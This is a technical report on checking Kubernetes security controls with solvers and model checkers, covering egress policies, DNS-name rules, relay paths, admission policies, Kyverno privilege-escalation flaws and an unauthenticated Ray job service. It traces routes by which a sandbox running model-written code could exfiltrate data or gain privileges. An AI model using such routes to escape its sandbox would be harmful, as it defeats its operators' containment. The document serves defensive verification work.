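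Adding 169.254.0.0/16 to the exceptions fixes this policy, but any other NetworkPolicy that selects the loaders could still permit the address. An Admin-tier Deny rule is safer because developers cannot override it. Even then, the company should check how its provider delivers metadata, because some providers run a metadata server on each node, and NetworkPolicy cannot block traffic between a pod and its own node.

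Address translation makes some questions impossible to answer from the policy alone. If a pod connects to a Kubernetes Service that forwards to an outside address, Kubernetes does not define whether the network plugin checks the destination against the policy's IP range before or after the destination is rewritten. A sound checker should test both cases or return "maybe", as the Aalto tool does.

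The cloud network beyond the cluster has its own routes and firewalls, which may block traffic that the cluster permits. *Network Services Anomalies in NFV* describes Tiros, an AWS tool that checks this layer by giving a snapshot of the network to a Datalog engine, an SMT solver and a theorem prover. A team can prove that a connection is impossible by showing that either layer blocks it, but proving that it works requires showing that both layers allow it.

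### Rules based on domain names

Outside services often change their IP addresses, so administrators prefer to allow them by domain name, such as `my-service.com`. Kubernetes' *NPEP-133* proposes an experimental field for this in ClusterNetworkPolicy. A name can start with a wildcard, so `*.kubernetes.io` covers every subdomain of `kubernetes.io` but not `kubernetes.io` itself. Several plugins already have their own versions of this feature.

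The network plugin still filters by address, so it has to learn which addresses belong to each name. Many plugins do this by watching the pod's DNS lookups. When a lookup for `my-service.com` returns 1.2.3.4, the plugin permits new connections to that address until the DNS record expires. Let A(n, t) be the addresses that the plugin accepts for name n at time t. A rule for n then permits address a if:

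a ∈ A(n, t)

No Kubernetes object contains A, the addresses that DNS returns for each name. If a checker leaves A unconstrained, the solver can choose any address, so every destination appears reachable. If the checker uses today's lookup results, its proof may be out of date within minutes. This is a particular problem for services such as Amazon's S3 storage. *CFP-28427* (Callendrello and Wicki, 2024) describes S3 as returning a large and constantly varying set of addresses. A practical compromise is to prove that a pod can reach only the listed names, and to state that the proof assumes DNS returns the right addresses for them. NPEP-133 requires plugins that watch DNS traffic to trust only the cluster's designated DNS server, because a forged answer could allow traffic to another address.

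The proposal allows domain names only in Accept rules because missing one of a permitted service's addresses blocks legitimate traffic, while missing a forbidden service's address would let the connection through. An older OpenShift feature allows denial by name, and a report in Red Hat's issue tracker describes a Deny rule that worked for one container registry but not for `registry-1.docker.io`. According to the documentation quoted there, the pod and the policy controller look up names separately, so the pod may receive a new address before the controller does.

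Removing a name from the allowlist does not necessarily stop traffic to it. On Google's service, existing connections stay open after someone deletes a domain-name policy, according to Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies*. A team that removes a destination during an incident may also need to restart the pods.

### Endpoints shared with other tenants

Several websites can share one IP address, for example behind a content delivery network, which serves copies of many companies' files. According to the Kubernetes project, domain-name rules cannot tell such sites apart. A pod allowed to connect to one can therefore connect to the others at that address, even if they are not on the allowlist.

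Allowlists that include storage services have a similar weakness, even when DNS works perfectly. NPEP-133 is intended partly to let every pod reach all of a cloud provider's services through a wildcard such as `*.my-cloud-provider.com`. Those services also store other customers' data, so an intruder with an account at the same provider could send stolen files to that account, and the allowlist would permit it.

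A checker can expose this problem by treating a destination as a pair (e, k), where e is the network endpoint and k is the customer account behind it. The property to prove is that pods can send data only to accounts that the company owns:

∀p ∀e ∀k [CanSend(p, e, k) → k ∈ Owned]

NetworkPolicy restricts which network endpoints a workload can reach, but not which accounts it can use there. A solver checking that data goes only to approved accounts can therefore return another customer's account at an allowed endpoint as a counterexample. To prove the property, the model has to include another control that restricts the account, such as a private link to a single storage account. A private link to the whole storage service keeps traffic off the public internet, but needs an additional policy that lists the permitted accounts. APIs for code hosting, logging or language models also need account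 restrictions, because anyone with an account may be able to store or retrieve data through them.

### Indirect egress through a relay

In the matrix above, the entry from sandbox to internet is 0, so a direct check passes. But the sandbox can connect to the mirror, which can connect to the internet. The mirror is a relay, a permitted service that can make connections for the workloads that connect to it.

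Ordinary network analysis does not follow this route. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) gives a standard definition of reachability, in which a source reaches a target if the network's forwarding rules carry its traffic there without dropping or looping it. It also defines a waypoint as a point the traffic passes through on the way. A relay differs from a waypoint because it ends one connection and opens another. The sandbox's traffic stops at the mirror, so an analyser that follows packets would correctly report that the sandbox cannot reach the internet.

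To include relays, let D(x, y) mean that x may connect directly to y, and let L be the set of relays. Indirect reachability R is the smallest relation that satisfies two rules:

- If D(x, y), then R(x, y).
- If R(x, z), z ∈ L and D(z, y), then R(x, y).

This is the transitive closure of D through the relays, and a Datalog program can calculate it in two lines:

```
reach(X, Y) :- direct(X, Y).
reach(X, Y) :- reach(X, Z), relay(Z), direct(Z, Y).
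```

Like effective permissions, R is a least fixed point. For the sandbox, the program starts with the mirror. The mirror is a relay, so the program adds the trainers and the internet, which the mirror can reach. The trainers are not relays, so the program stops. The property "no sandbox can reach the internet" now fails, with the path sandbox → mirror → internet as the counterexample.

The result depends heavily on what the model lets a relay do:

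| Assumption | What the sandbox can reach besides the mirror |
|---|---|
| No relays | Nothing |
| The mirror forwards only to its configured package registry | The registry |
| The mirror forwards anywhere its network policy permits | Trainers, internet |
| Every pod forwards anywhere its network policy permits | Trainers, store, internet |

The last assumption produces the most false alarms. Under it, a verifier reports that a sandbox can reach the checkpoint store through the mirror and a trainer, although neither would be expected to forward such a request. In a cluster with thousands of pods and a few shared services, the verifier would report that almost everything can reach almost everything else, and engineers would soon ignore the reports.

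The second assumption is much more precise. It replaces D(z, y) in the second rule with D(z, y) ∧ F(z, y), where F(z, y) means that relay z will forward to y. No Kubernetes object contains F, so someone has to read the mirror's settings and describe them in the model. The assumption holds only while the mirror works as intended, because an intruder who exploits a flaw in the mirror can use every connection that the mirror's pod may open.

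Administrators can run the check under both assumptions, using the precise version to test the normal design and the broader one to test what happens if a relay fails. OpenAI's goal is that no single compromised pod should provide a route to the internet. To test for this, a checker can run once for each pod, assuming that the pod forwards to anything its policy permits while the others follow their normal settings. Ana's cluster fails this test when the compromised pod is the mirror. Limiting the mirror's egress to the registry would remove the general route to the internet, though the registry may share its address or accept uploads from other people.

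Some warnings that look like false alarms are accurate. If the cluster's DNS service forwards lookups for outside names, a strict check will flag every pod that can use DNS, even one with no other route out. The DNS service is a relay too in this case, because each lookup can carry a little information out of the cluster. NPEP-133 deliberately leaves lookups unrestricted, so a pod that may connect only to `my-service.com` can still look up any other name. For a sandbox that needs only the mirror, the company could provide a DNS server that resolves internal names and forwards nothing.

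The company could also split the mirror in two. A downloader fetches approved packages from the internet and puts them in storage. A separate server with no internet access reads them and supplies them to the sandboxes. The sandboxes can then reach the server and, through it, the storage, but the storage opens no connections of its own, so the transitive check passes.

However, the check could pass wrongly if the server can write to the storage and the downloader reads what the server writes. Data can then travel from a sandbox to the internet even though no chain of connections leads there. To catch this, the model needs edges that show which way data moves as well as edges that show who opens each connection. The server must have read-only access to the storage, which is set in the storage system's permissions and not in any network policy.

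## Verifying admission controls: which workloads may run

Network policies cover pods on the cluster's pod network. A pod that sets `hostNetwork: true` uses its node's network instead, and many network plugins then treat its traffic as the node's, which NetworkPolicy cannot reliably restrict. Privileged containers are even more dangerous. Host networking and privileged mode are both set in the pod's specification, so administrators have to control them through admission.

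RBAC cannot decide which workloads may run based on their settings, because it ignores an object's contents. Two requests that differ only in the `privileged` field get the same answer. Käldström gives several reasons for keeping objects away from authorizers. If the API server had to decode every object before authorization, it would use memory and processor time on requests it would then refuse, and an attacker could exploit this to overload it. Admission may also edit the object several times after authorization, so the authorizer would judge a version that the cluster never stores.

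Administrators therefore grant overly broad permissions in RBAC and use admission rules to block some of what those permissions allow. The admission rule must be active before the role binding is created and stay active until the binding is deleted. Otherwise, nothing will block the dangerous pods for a period.

### From the submitted pod to the stored one

Admission has two phases, with a schema check between them:

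1. **Mutation.** Built-in controllers, MutatingAdmissionPolicy objects and outside services called webhooks can edit the object. The API server may call a webhook again if a later one changed the object. MutatingAdmissionPolicy has been stable since version 1.36, according to the list of feature gates published by Kubernetes.
2. **Schema check.** The API server confirms that the edited object has valid fields and values.
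3. **Validation.** Built-in controllers, ValidatingAdmissionPolicy objects and more webhooks accept or reject the object but cannot edit it.

Let o′ be the object after mutation, and Vₖ the condition that validator k imposes. The API server stores the object if this formula is true:

Stored(r, o′) = Authorized(r) ∧ Schema(o′) ∧ ∀k [Matchₖ(r, o′) → Vₖ(r, o′)]

Every validator that matches the request must accept it. (The formula assumes that all webhooks respond, since some let requests through when they are down.) Adding a validator can only reduce what the cluster accepts, so an exemption has to be part of the validator that would otherwise reject the pod.

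For some properties, a checker can ignore mutation. Suppose the property is that the cluster never stores a privileged pod. The validators check the mutated object, o′, so the checker can treat o′ as unknown. If the solver finds no violation, then no mutator can cause one, even a badly written one. This can produce false alarms, because the solver may return a pod that a mutator would always have corrected. But to predict whether the cluster will accept Ana's job, the checker has to model the mutators.

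A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy does nothing without a binding, a second object that sets where the policy applies and what happens when a pod fails it. If the binding only warns the user or writes an audit record, the API server still admits the pod. A checker that reads only the policy can therefore conclude that a pod would be blocked when the API server would admit it.

### The Pod Security Standards

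Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels of restrictions for pods, so few administrators need to write their rules from scratch. Privileged has no restrictions, Baseline blocks known ways of gaining privileges but accepts a pod with default settings, and Restricted follows current advice for hardening pods. The levels are cumulative, so any pod that passes Restricted also passes Baseline.

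Nirmata's *Baseline profile* splits Baseline into 11 controls, including those on privileged containers, directories mounted from the node, and sharing the node's namespaces. According to Giant Swarm's *Security policy enforcement*, Baseline lets a pod use about 14 Linux capabilities, while Restricted makes it drop them all and lets it add back only `NET_BIND_SERVICE`, which allows a program to listen on low-numbered ports.

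A built-in Kubernetes admission controller enforces these levels. It reads the level from a label on the namespace, so anyone who can edit that label can lower the level.

A team that writes its own rules can also use the standards instead of defining for itself what counts as dangerous. If A is the team's policy and B is Baseline, each solution to A(o) ∧ ¬B(o) is a pod that the team's policy accepts and Baseline rejects.

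### A rule that checks only the main containers

This policy is meant to forbid privileged containers. Its condition is in CEL (Common Expression Language), the small language that ValidatingAdmissionPolicy uses:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: no-privileged
spec:
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
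      resources: ["pods"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.containers.all(c,
        !c.?securityContext.?privileged.orValue(false))
```

The expression goes through the pod's main containers and requires `privileged` to be false or absent in each. But a pod can have two other lists of containers. Init containers run before the main ones start, and ephemeral containers are ones that somebody adds to a running pod, usually for debugging. Let M(o), I(o) and E(o) be the three lists, and let priv(c) mean that container c is privileged. Then:

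Admitted(o) = ∀c ∈ M(o) ¬priv(c)

Privileged(o) = ∃c ∈ M(o) ∪ I(o) ∪ E(o) priv(c)

A violation is a pod that makes both true. The first formula rules out privileged main containers, so "admitted and privileged" reduces to:

[∀c ∈ M(o) ¬priv(c)] ∧ [∃c ∈ I(o) ∪ E(o) priv(c)]

A solver could return this pod:

```yaml
spec:
  initContainers:
  - name: prepare-data
    image: registry.example.com/tools:v1
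    securityContext:
      privileged: true
  containers:
  - name: trainer
    image: registry.example.com/trainer:v2
```

The init container exits before training begins, but while it runs it has full access to the node.

The container lists can be any length, but the solver doesn't need the kind of quantifier that made Cedar's first encoding undecidable. The rule and the property both apply to each container separately, so removing a harmless container from a counterexample leaves another counterexample, as long as one main container remains (the schema requires one). If any violation exists, there must be one with just two containers, so the solver only has to search pods of that size. This reasoning doesn't hold for rules that count containers or compare them with each other.

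To repair the policy, an administrator would add the same test for the init and ephemeral container lists. This closes the gap only for init containers. Ephemeral containers are added through the `pods/ephemeralcontainers` subresource, which is missing from the policy's `resources` list, so the API server never evaluates the expression for those requests. Once the administrator also adds the subresource, the formula has no solution. Baseline doesn't have this gap because its controls name every container list and, according to the Kubernetes documentation, one failing container is enough to reject the whole pod.

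### Which images may run

A pod with harmless settings can still run harmful software, so many companies also restrict container images. Ali, Imran and colleagues (2024) describe such a rule in *Implementation of New Security Features in CMSWEB Kubernetes Cluster at CERN*, for a cluster that serves the CMS particle-physics experiment. They used Gatekeeper, an admission service whose rules are written in Rego, to require that every image name begin with a prefix from an approved list, and they allowed only the cluster's own repository. Gatekeeper also audits objects created before a rule was added, which admission control alone would not check until someone changed them.

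Prefix rules are easy to get slightly wrong. If the list contains `registry.example.com` with no final slash, a solver that handles strings can return `registry.example.community/tool`, which starts with the right characters but belongs to a different site.

Even a correct prefix only limits where an image comes from. Ana's image name ends in a tag, `v2`, and anyone who can write to the repository can point that tag at different contents. A digest is a hash of the image's manifest, which lists the hashes of its contents, so the digest identifies one exact image. An allowlist of digests is the easiest kind to verify because it is a finite set of strings, but it is also the most work to maintain because every new build needs a new entry.

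Signatures reduce that work. The build system signs each digest with a private key, and an admission service checks the signature with the matching public key. If the pod refers to a tag, the service should replace the tag with the digest it checked, or the node may later download a different image. A solver would represent the check as an unknown relation Signed(d, k), meaning that key k signed digest d. It could then prove that every admitted image has a signature from the company's release key, but not that the release process signs only safe images. The company needs a webhook to check signatures because CEL expressions in a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy cannot fetch them from a registry.

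The allowlist has to cover every field that can specify an image. Image volumes, stable since Kubernetes 1.36, mount an image's files into a container and are a convenient way to deliver model weights. They are declared in the pod's list of volumes, so a rule that checks only the three lists of containers would miss them. Image rules also don't restrict what a container downloads after it starts. Ana's sandboxes can run an approved image and then install whatever the package mirror offers.

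### CEL, Rego and Kyverno

How far a solver can analyse an admission rule depends mostly on what data the rule can read. Kyverno is a policy engine with rules written as YAML patterns or in CEL.

| | Where it runs | What a rule can read | Main obstacle to analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEL in ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | Inside the API server | The request, the old and new object, its namespace, a parameter object, and the requester's permissions | Lists of any length and some string operations |
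| Rego in Gatekeeper | A separate service | The request and copies of other objects in the cluster | Searches across other objects, combined with negation |
| Kyverno | A separate service | The request, ConfigMaps and the results of API calls | Answers from outside the request |

CEL is the most promising of the three. It has no recursion and no loops except over lists and maps, and the API server stops an expression that exceeds a computation limit. Because the API server also limits the size of objects, most questions about a CEL rule are decidable in principle by trying every possible object, but this would take far too long. In practice, an encoder would translate CEL's types much as Cedar's compiler does. If a rule checks the requester's permissions, the encoder can insert the RBAC formula there, as long as RBAC is the only authorizer.

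Rego forbids recursive rules, which removes one reason Datalog programs are hard to compare. But its rules can still combine negation with searches over other objects, which is enough to make equivalence undecidable. Filters like KubeFence's only compare each field with a template, so they would be easy to encode.

Sissodiya and colleagues translated admission policies into first-order logic, but their three test cases cover far less than a whole policy language. A team should expect to work with a fragment of CEL or Rego that covers field comparisons and tests on lists and string prefixes. The team can keep the analysis sound by allowing any unsupported function to return any value. The solver may then report violations that could never happen, but it will not miss a real one.

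Partial evaluation simplifies a rule using whatever is already known, which can shrink the problem before the solver starts. If the question concerns only Ana and `training`, many conditions become true or false. CEL, Cedar and Rego's engine all support partial evaluation. Käldström cites an argument by Cedar's developers that the technique works well only when every expression has a definite type, which Rego doesn't guarantee.

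Two engines that both use CEL may still need different models. According to a vulnerability record published by GCVE, Kyverno 1.16.0 and later have unrestricted CEL functions for making web requests. A Kyverno rule that used these functions could decide the same admission request differently depending on what a web server returned, and no formula over the cluster's objects would capture that.

### Exemptions for GPUs, storage and fast networks

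An AI cluster cannot apply Baseline to every workload, because its GPU and storage drivers usually need privileged access. Kubernetes leaves such cases to administrators because privileges above Baseline are usually specific to one application.

High-speed networking is more awkward because the training jobs themselves often need the exemption. Many jobs let the network card read and write memory directly, so their containers need the `IPC_LOCK` capability to keep that memory in place. Baseline does not permit this capability, and the built-in controller has only three levels, so the quick solution is to label the `training` namespace as Privileged. That removes the controller's restrictions from every pod there, although the jobs need only one extra capability.

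A custom policy cannot loosen Baseline, because every validator must accept the pod. The company can set the built-in level to Privileged in `training` and add its own policy A, which repeats Baseline but allows `IPC_LOCK`. It should then confirm that A(o) ∧ ¬B⁺(o) has no solution, where B⁺ is Baseline with that one change, so that A accepts nothing B⁺ rejects. This check catches any control that someone forgot to copy into A, which would leave `training` less protected than before.

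The next question is who can use an exemption. This depends on what the policy uses to recognise an exempt pod:

| The policy exempts pods by | Who can use the exemption |
|---|---|
| The user who makes the request | That user, or, if the user is a controller, anyone who can create the objects it acts on |
| Namespace | Anyone who can get a pod created there |
| A label on the namespace | The same people, and anyone who can edit the label |
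| A label on the pod | Anyone who can create pods where the policy applies |
| The pod's service account | Anyone who can create pods in that account's namespace |
| Image | Anyone who can create a pod with that image, including with a different command |

An exemption for the requester is often broader than it sounds. GPU drivers normally run as a DaemonSet, an object that places a pod on each node, and the DaemonSet controller submits those pods under its own identity. Exempting that controller would therefore exempt every DaemonSet in the cluster. Exempting a dedicated namespace is usually better, because RBAC can then limit who creates workloads there.

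Let Z be the set of exempt namespaces. The identities that can use the exemption are those for which this is true:

CanUse(i) = [∃n ∈ Z: i can create workloads in n] ∨ [i can change Z] ∨ [i can edit the policy or its binding]

Here "can" must mean effective permissions. In the invented cluster, `gpu-system` would be exempt, and the intended users would be `gpu-operator`, `gpu-test` and the administrators. A check of direct permissions would find nothing wrong. Unless the administrators have already moved `gpu-test` to its own namespace, the fixed-point calculation adds `notebook`, which is not an intended user.

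The second condition matters for GPUs even in clusters with no custom policies. Dynamic Resource Allocation lets a workload request `adminAccess` to devices that other workloads are using, as monitoring tools need to do. Kubernetes allows this only in namespaces with the label `resource.kubernetes.io/admin-access: "true"`, so permission to edit a namespace's labels can be enough to reach another team's GPUs. For the third condition, administrators can load the policy from a file on the API server's disk. Kubernetes reloads these files when they change but keeps using the previous version if the new one is invalid, so the file on disk may not be the policy in force.

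The calculation also assumes that controllers create pods only where they should. In September, developers fixed a flaw in the controller for StatefulSets, which manage pods that need stable names and storage. According to Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026), a user with write access to two kinds of object in one namespace could make the controller create a pod in another (CVE-2026-2270, severity 5.9). On an unpatched cluster, that user could have got a pod into an exempt namespace even if the proof about RBAC was correct. Version 1.37.1 includes the fix.

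### Conditional authorization

Many of these problems arise because RBAC holds one half of a rule and admission the other. KEP-5681, the proposal for conditional authorization, would let one policy cover both. In Käldström's example, Alice may create storage claims only if they use the storage class `dev`. When she sends a request, the authorizer fills in everything it knows, such as her name and the verb, and is left with:

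```
object.spec.storageClassName == "dev"
```

It returns this condition to the API server, which enforces it during validation, after any mutation. If Eve, who has no permissions, sends the same request, the policy is false whatever the object contains, so the API server can refuse her request without decoding the object.

Users could see these conditions by querying their own permissions. Today, they learn about an admission rule when their request violates it. The conditions also come from a single snapshot of the policy, so if someone edited the policy during a request, that request could not be checked against a mix of old and new rules.

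For verification, the most useful part of the proposal is its requirement that the two-step decision always match the one the authorizer would have made if it had seen the object. A checker could then translate the policy as one function of the request and the object, without matching up role bindings and admission policies. This works only if the policy itself is available, but the proposal lets an authorizer return an opaque condition, such as the bare name `policy16`, which a solver cannot analyze. The first version would also cover only writes and connections, not reads. Käldström (2025) stressed to the Kubernetes developers in *Conditional Authorization, SIG Auth Deep Dive* that RBAC and ValidatingAdmissionPolicy would stay unchanged.

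Kubernetes's draft documentation labels the feature alpha, but it seems to have missed version 1.37, because that release's published list of feature gates does not include it. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 6, 2026* (2026) describes the fourth in a series of changes, this one to add the feature to the API server, during work on 1.38.

Companies do not yet have a safe way to let each team write its own ValidatingAdmissionPolicy objects. These objects are cluster-scoped, and Kubernetes doesn't restrict what they can do in the way it stops users from granting permissions they don't have. Käldström warns that anyone who can create one could block every write to the cluster.

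### The policy engine's own privileges

Kyverno lets teams write policies for their own namespaces, but it evaluates them using its own service account, which usually has access to much of the cluster. If a team's policy can make Kyverno fetch or change something outside the team's namespace, the team gains access that no role binding gives it.

CVE-2026-122313, published on 5 November, is a flaw of this kind. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-122313* (2026) describes it as improper privilege management that let tenants with rights in a single namespace escalate their privileges. It affects versions from 1.17.0 until 1.19.2, which fixed it, and is rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. OffSeq listed no known exploitation on the day of publication.

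Kyverno's developers had been fixing similar flaws all year. In January, *Kyverno Security Advisory* (Bugwadia, 2026) announced fixes for two flaws that affected every version. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-22039*, one of them let anyone who could create a policy in one namespace send API requests with Kyverno's identity, including requests to read other namespaces or create policies for the whole cluster. The fix restricted those requests but left the same weakness in the code that loads ConfigMaps, according to a later record from Intruder. Version 1.19.1 added another limit on API calls, but tenants could bypass that too, as Ferris (2026) reported in *Kyverno 1.19.1 Namespace Clamp Bypass Reaches Cluster Admin*. Version 1.19.2 also fixed a separate critical flaw in how policies look up resources, described in OffSeq's *Kyverno from 1.16.0 before 1.19.2 fails to validate path segments* (2026).

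Kubewarden, like Kyverno, has had trouble with policies that belong to one namespace. It used to block such policies from a fixed list of sensitive resources. Cuadrado Juan and Vanz (2026) explain in *Admission controller 1.38 Release* that its developers replaced this with a list of permitted resources after a security report. Kubewarden still accepts a policy that falls outside the new list but marks it `rejected` and does not enforce it, so a checker has to read each policy's status as well as its rules.

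An analysis that treats the engine only as a formula that returns true or false would miss all of these flaws. The engine is also an identity with permissions, so the calculation of effective permissions should include it. Suppose Ana's team lead can write Kyverno policies in `training` and do nothing else. An analyst can add a gain rule under which anyone who can write a policy can act as Kyverno's service account. After one round of the calculation, the lead has every permission that Kyverno has.

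This rule is too pessimistic for a patched cluster, much like the assumption that a relay forwards anywhere its network policy permits, but the calculation is still worth running both with and without it. The difference between the results is what the company would lose if someone exploited the next flaw in the engine. Administrators can reduce that loss by removing permissions that Kyverno's account doesn't need and by limiting who may write policies for Kyverno to evaluate.

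## Checking the controls together and as the cluster changes

The flaws in Kyverno let users with permission to write a policy use the engine's own service account. Ordinary applications can expose their service accounts in a similar way, especially if they run code they receive over the network. A NetworkPolicy permits the connection and a role binding determines what the code can do, so a team that checks the two separately may approve both without noticing what they allow together.

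### A job service that runs any program it receives

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across many machines. On Kubernetes, a Ray cluster consists of a head pod and several worker pods. Clients send programs for Ray to run to a job service on the head pod.

Suppose Ana's company runs a Ray cluster in the namespace `evaluation` to score the output of model-written code. Its pods use the service account `ray-runner`, which can read the namespace's secrets because the scoring jobs need a storage key. The sandboxes send their results to a web service on the head pod, so an engineer adds a network policy that lets them connect to it. The policy lists no port, so it also covers the job service, which has no authentication. The usual checks find nothing wrong:

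| Check | Answer |
|---|---|
| What can a sandbox's service account do? | Nothing |
| Who can act as `ray-runner`, according to RBAC? | Only the administrators |
| Where can a sandbox connect? | The package mirror and the Ray head pod, as intended |
| Do all the pods meet the Baseline standard? | Yes |

Each answer is correct for the control it covers, but a sandbox can still obtain the storage key, because any program it submits to the job service runs under the `ray-runner` service account. Any workload that can reach the job service over the network can therefore use that account's permissions.

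A checker can find this route if it combines the calculation of effective permissions with the one for relays. Four of the rules it needs are:

```
acts_as(P, A)    :- account(P, A).
acts_as(P, A)    :- reaches(P, Q, C), runs_code(Q, C), account(Q, A).
reaches(P, D, C) :- direct(P, D, C).
reaches(P, D, C) :- acts_as(P, A), creates_pods(A, N), permitted_from(N, D, C).
```

Here P and Q are pods, A is a service account, C is a port, D is a destination and N is a namespace. The second rule covers the Ray example. If P can reach a port where Q runs any code it receives, P can act as Q's service account. The last rule goes from permissions to connections. An account that can create pods in a namespace can also choose their labels, so it gains any connection that the network policies permit from that namespace, unless an admission policy restricts the labels. New permissions can therefore lead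 to new connections and vice versa, so the checker must apply all the rules together repeatedly until nothing changes.

Pod specifications supply `account`, and network policies supply `direct`. No Kubernetes object supplies `runs_code`, so somebody has to list the services that accept programs or commands, such as job services and notebook servers.

### Ray's authentication options

Ray has had built-in token authentication since version 2.52, but it was off by default in that version. VulnCheck lists that default as a vulnerability with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, because anyone with network access could submit jobs. According to Ray's documentation, authentication is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. Before 2.61, administrators of remote clusters have to turn it on themselves. In 2.61, they can still turn it off by setting `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled`.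 Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it.

A checker needs both the value of `RAY_AUTH_MODE` and the Ray version. If the variable is unset, a multi-node cluster on version 2.58 accepts jobs from anyone who can connect, while one on 2.61 requires a token.

When authentication is on, the second rule must also require that P can obtain the token. All nodes and clients in a Ray cluster share one token, which does not expire. KubeRay, the operator that manages Ray on Kubernetes, can generate the token and store it in a Secret. Anyone who can read Secrets in that namespace and reach the service can then submit jobs. Ray has no access controls between developers on the same cluster, so the checker should assume that anyone with the token can do whatever `ray-runner` can.

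From version 2.55, administrators can instead use Kubernetes RBAC to authenticate Ray's users. This should be easier to verify, since role bindings would then show who has access to Ray.

The company could also limit what an attacker could do with the service account. Google Cloud advises giving a Ray service account no role bindings until it needs them, and not mounting its token in the Ray pods, because Ray jobs do not normally call the Kubernetes API. The company could mount the one storage key that the jobs need and remove `ray-runner`'s permission to read secrets. A sandbox that reached the job service could still take that key, so the network policy should also allow only the scoring service's port.

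### RBAC and network rules in one graph

Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino have tried to answer questions about both controls from a single model. In a master's thesis, Nobili (2025), in *Towards a query-driven approach for the verification of Kubernetes configuration*, represents a cluster as a graph with four types of edge:

- *Contains* edges form a tree from the cluster down to namespaces, types of object, individual objects and subresources.
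- *Binds* edges connect users, groups and service accounts to roles.
- *Grants* edges connect roles to the objects they cover, and carry the permitted verbs.
- *Connects* edges show the traffic that network policies permit, with its protocol and port.

A subject s may perform verb v on object o if a path through the graph permits it:

authorized(s, v, o) = ∃r ∃t [Binds(s, r) ∧ Grants(r, v, t) ∧ t ≼ o]

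Here r is a role, and t ≼ o means that t is o or contains o. A role that grants access to all pods in a namespace therefore needs one edge to the group of pods, and each pod inherits the permission.

The query language has two basic forms. A `has` query returns true or false, and a `list` query returns the matching items. A plus sign means "at least one", and administrators can join true-or-false queries with `and` or `or`. They could ask about the Ray cluster like this:

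```
[sa(ray-runner@evaluation)] has ([Permission([get], [Secret@evaluation])])
and
+[Pod@sandboxes] has ([Connection(Pod@evaluation#app=ray-head, 8265, TCP, egress)])
```

The first part of the query checks whether `ray-runner` can read secrets, and the second checks whether any sandbox can connect to the job service on port 8265. Both are true, so the query would reveal the danger to someone who already suspected it. But it doesn't require the head pod to run as `ray-runner`, so it would also return true for an unrelated account that can read those secrets.

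The language doesn't allow more direct questions, such as whether a network endpoint has an RBAC permission. The facts the program passes to Prolog also don't link pods to their service accounts. With those links and a list of services that run code, Prolog could find the Ray route without anyone naming it in advance.

Nobili tested the method on one small web application with a frontend pod and a backend pod. The graph had 521 nodes, most of them for system objects, along with 4,262 grants, three role bindings and three network rules. On a laptop, the program took 0.27 seconds to build the graph and 5.9 seconds to load it into Prolog. Each query then took about a millisecond or less. The program loads the graph only once per snapshot, so an administrator could run hundreds of queries in little additional time.

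The queries were fast, but their answers are less convincing. One query tested whether the frontend could connect to the backend on port 5000. It checked only the inbound rules, so Prolog returned true because the backend's inbound policy permits the connection. Kubernetes would block the connection, however, because the frontend's outbound policy permits only ports 80 and 443.

Another test looked for cases where someone can run commands in a pod that can reach the internet. It counted a pod as having internet access only if a rule explicitly permits traffic to 0.0.0.0/0. The frontend has such a rule. The backend has no outbound policy, so it can also reach the internet, but the test would miss it. If somebody deleted the frontend's outbound policy, both pods would have unrestricted egress, but the test would report that neither could reach the internet. The graph records which pods have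 policies in each direction, so better Prolog rules could fix both mistakes.

The prototype also ignores namespace selectors, and Nobili translated the queries into Prolog by hand. Pizzato and colleagues, from the same group, later replaced Prolog with the Z3 solver. Their tests include a stricter joint check of whether any user can run commands in a pod that can itself communicate with an outside address. Requiring the permission and the connection to involve the same pod removes one source of false alarms.

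### States, transitions and invariants

A cluster can be safe in a snapshot even though it was unsafe a minute earlier. Checking a changing cluster requires a set of possible states, a formula Init(s) for the starting states, and a relation Next(s, s′) that is true if one step can take the cluster from s to s′. A step might be a user deleting a policy, a controller creating a pod, the scheduler choosing a node, or a node failing. An invariant is a property that holds in every state the cluster can reach.

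Suppose a script replaces the network policy for the sandboxes by deleting the old one and then creating a new one. Meanwhile, the Job controller starts sandboxes whenever there is work. The invariant is that no sandbox runs without an outbound policy:

running → (old ∨ new)

A model checker would find this sequence:

| Step | Old policy | New policy | Sandbox running | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
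| Start | Yes | No | No | Holds |
| The script deletes the old policy | No | No | No | Holds |
| The Job controller starts a sandbox | No | No | Yes | Broken |
| The script creates the new policy | No | Yes | Yes | Holds |

If a script replaces a network policy by deleting the old one and then creating the new one, the sandboxes briefly have no policy, yet checks before and after the change would both pass. The script should create the new policy before deleting the old one. For a moment the sandboxes could then make any connection that either policy permits, which is still much safer than having no policy.

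A verifier can prove an invariant I by exploring every reachable state or by induction. Induction requires two proofs:

Init(s) → I(s)

I(s) ∧ Next(s, s′) → I(s′)

An SMT solver can often check these formulas without listing the states. A true invariant may still fail the second test, because that test also covers starting states that satisfy I but that the cluster never reaches. Someone then has to add conditions to I to exclude such states.

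### How models stay small enough to check

Exploring every state soon becomes impractical. If each of 20 pods can be pending, running or failed, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. Events can also happen in different orders. If five controllers each take four steps, those steps can interleave in about 306 billion ways. Researchers call this rapid growth state explosion.

Abstraction removes details that do not affect the property being checked. If the 20 pods are interchangeable, the model can record only how many are in each phase, which reduces 3.5 billion combinations to 231. When several orders of events lead to the same outcome, a model checker can also skip some of them. These reductions don't change the result of the check if their assumptions are right, but the pods are no longer interchangeable if one sandbox has different labels from the others.

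A cruder approach is to bound what the verifier checks, for example to clusters with up to six nodes or sequences of up to ten steps. If the model is accurate, any violation the verifier finds is real, but finding none doesn't rule out violations in larger clusters or longer sequences.

*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to Kubernetes controllers. It uses simplified models of six controllers, including the scheduler and the autoscaler that changes the number of pods. SPIN, a model checker for concurrent programs, then explores the orders in which controllers and outside events can act.

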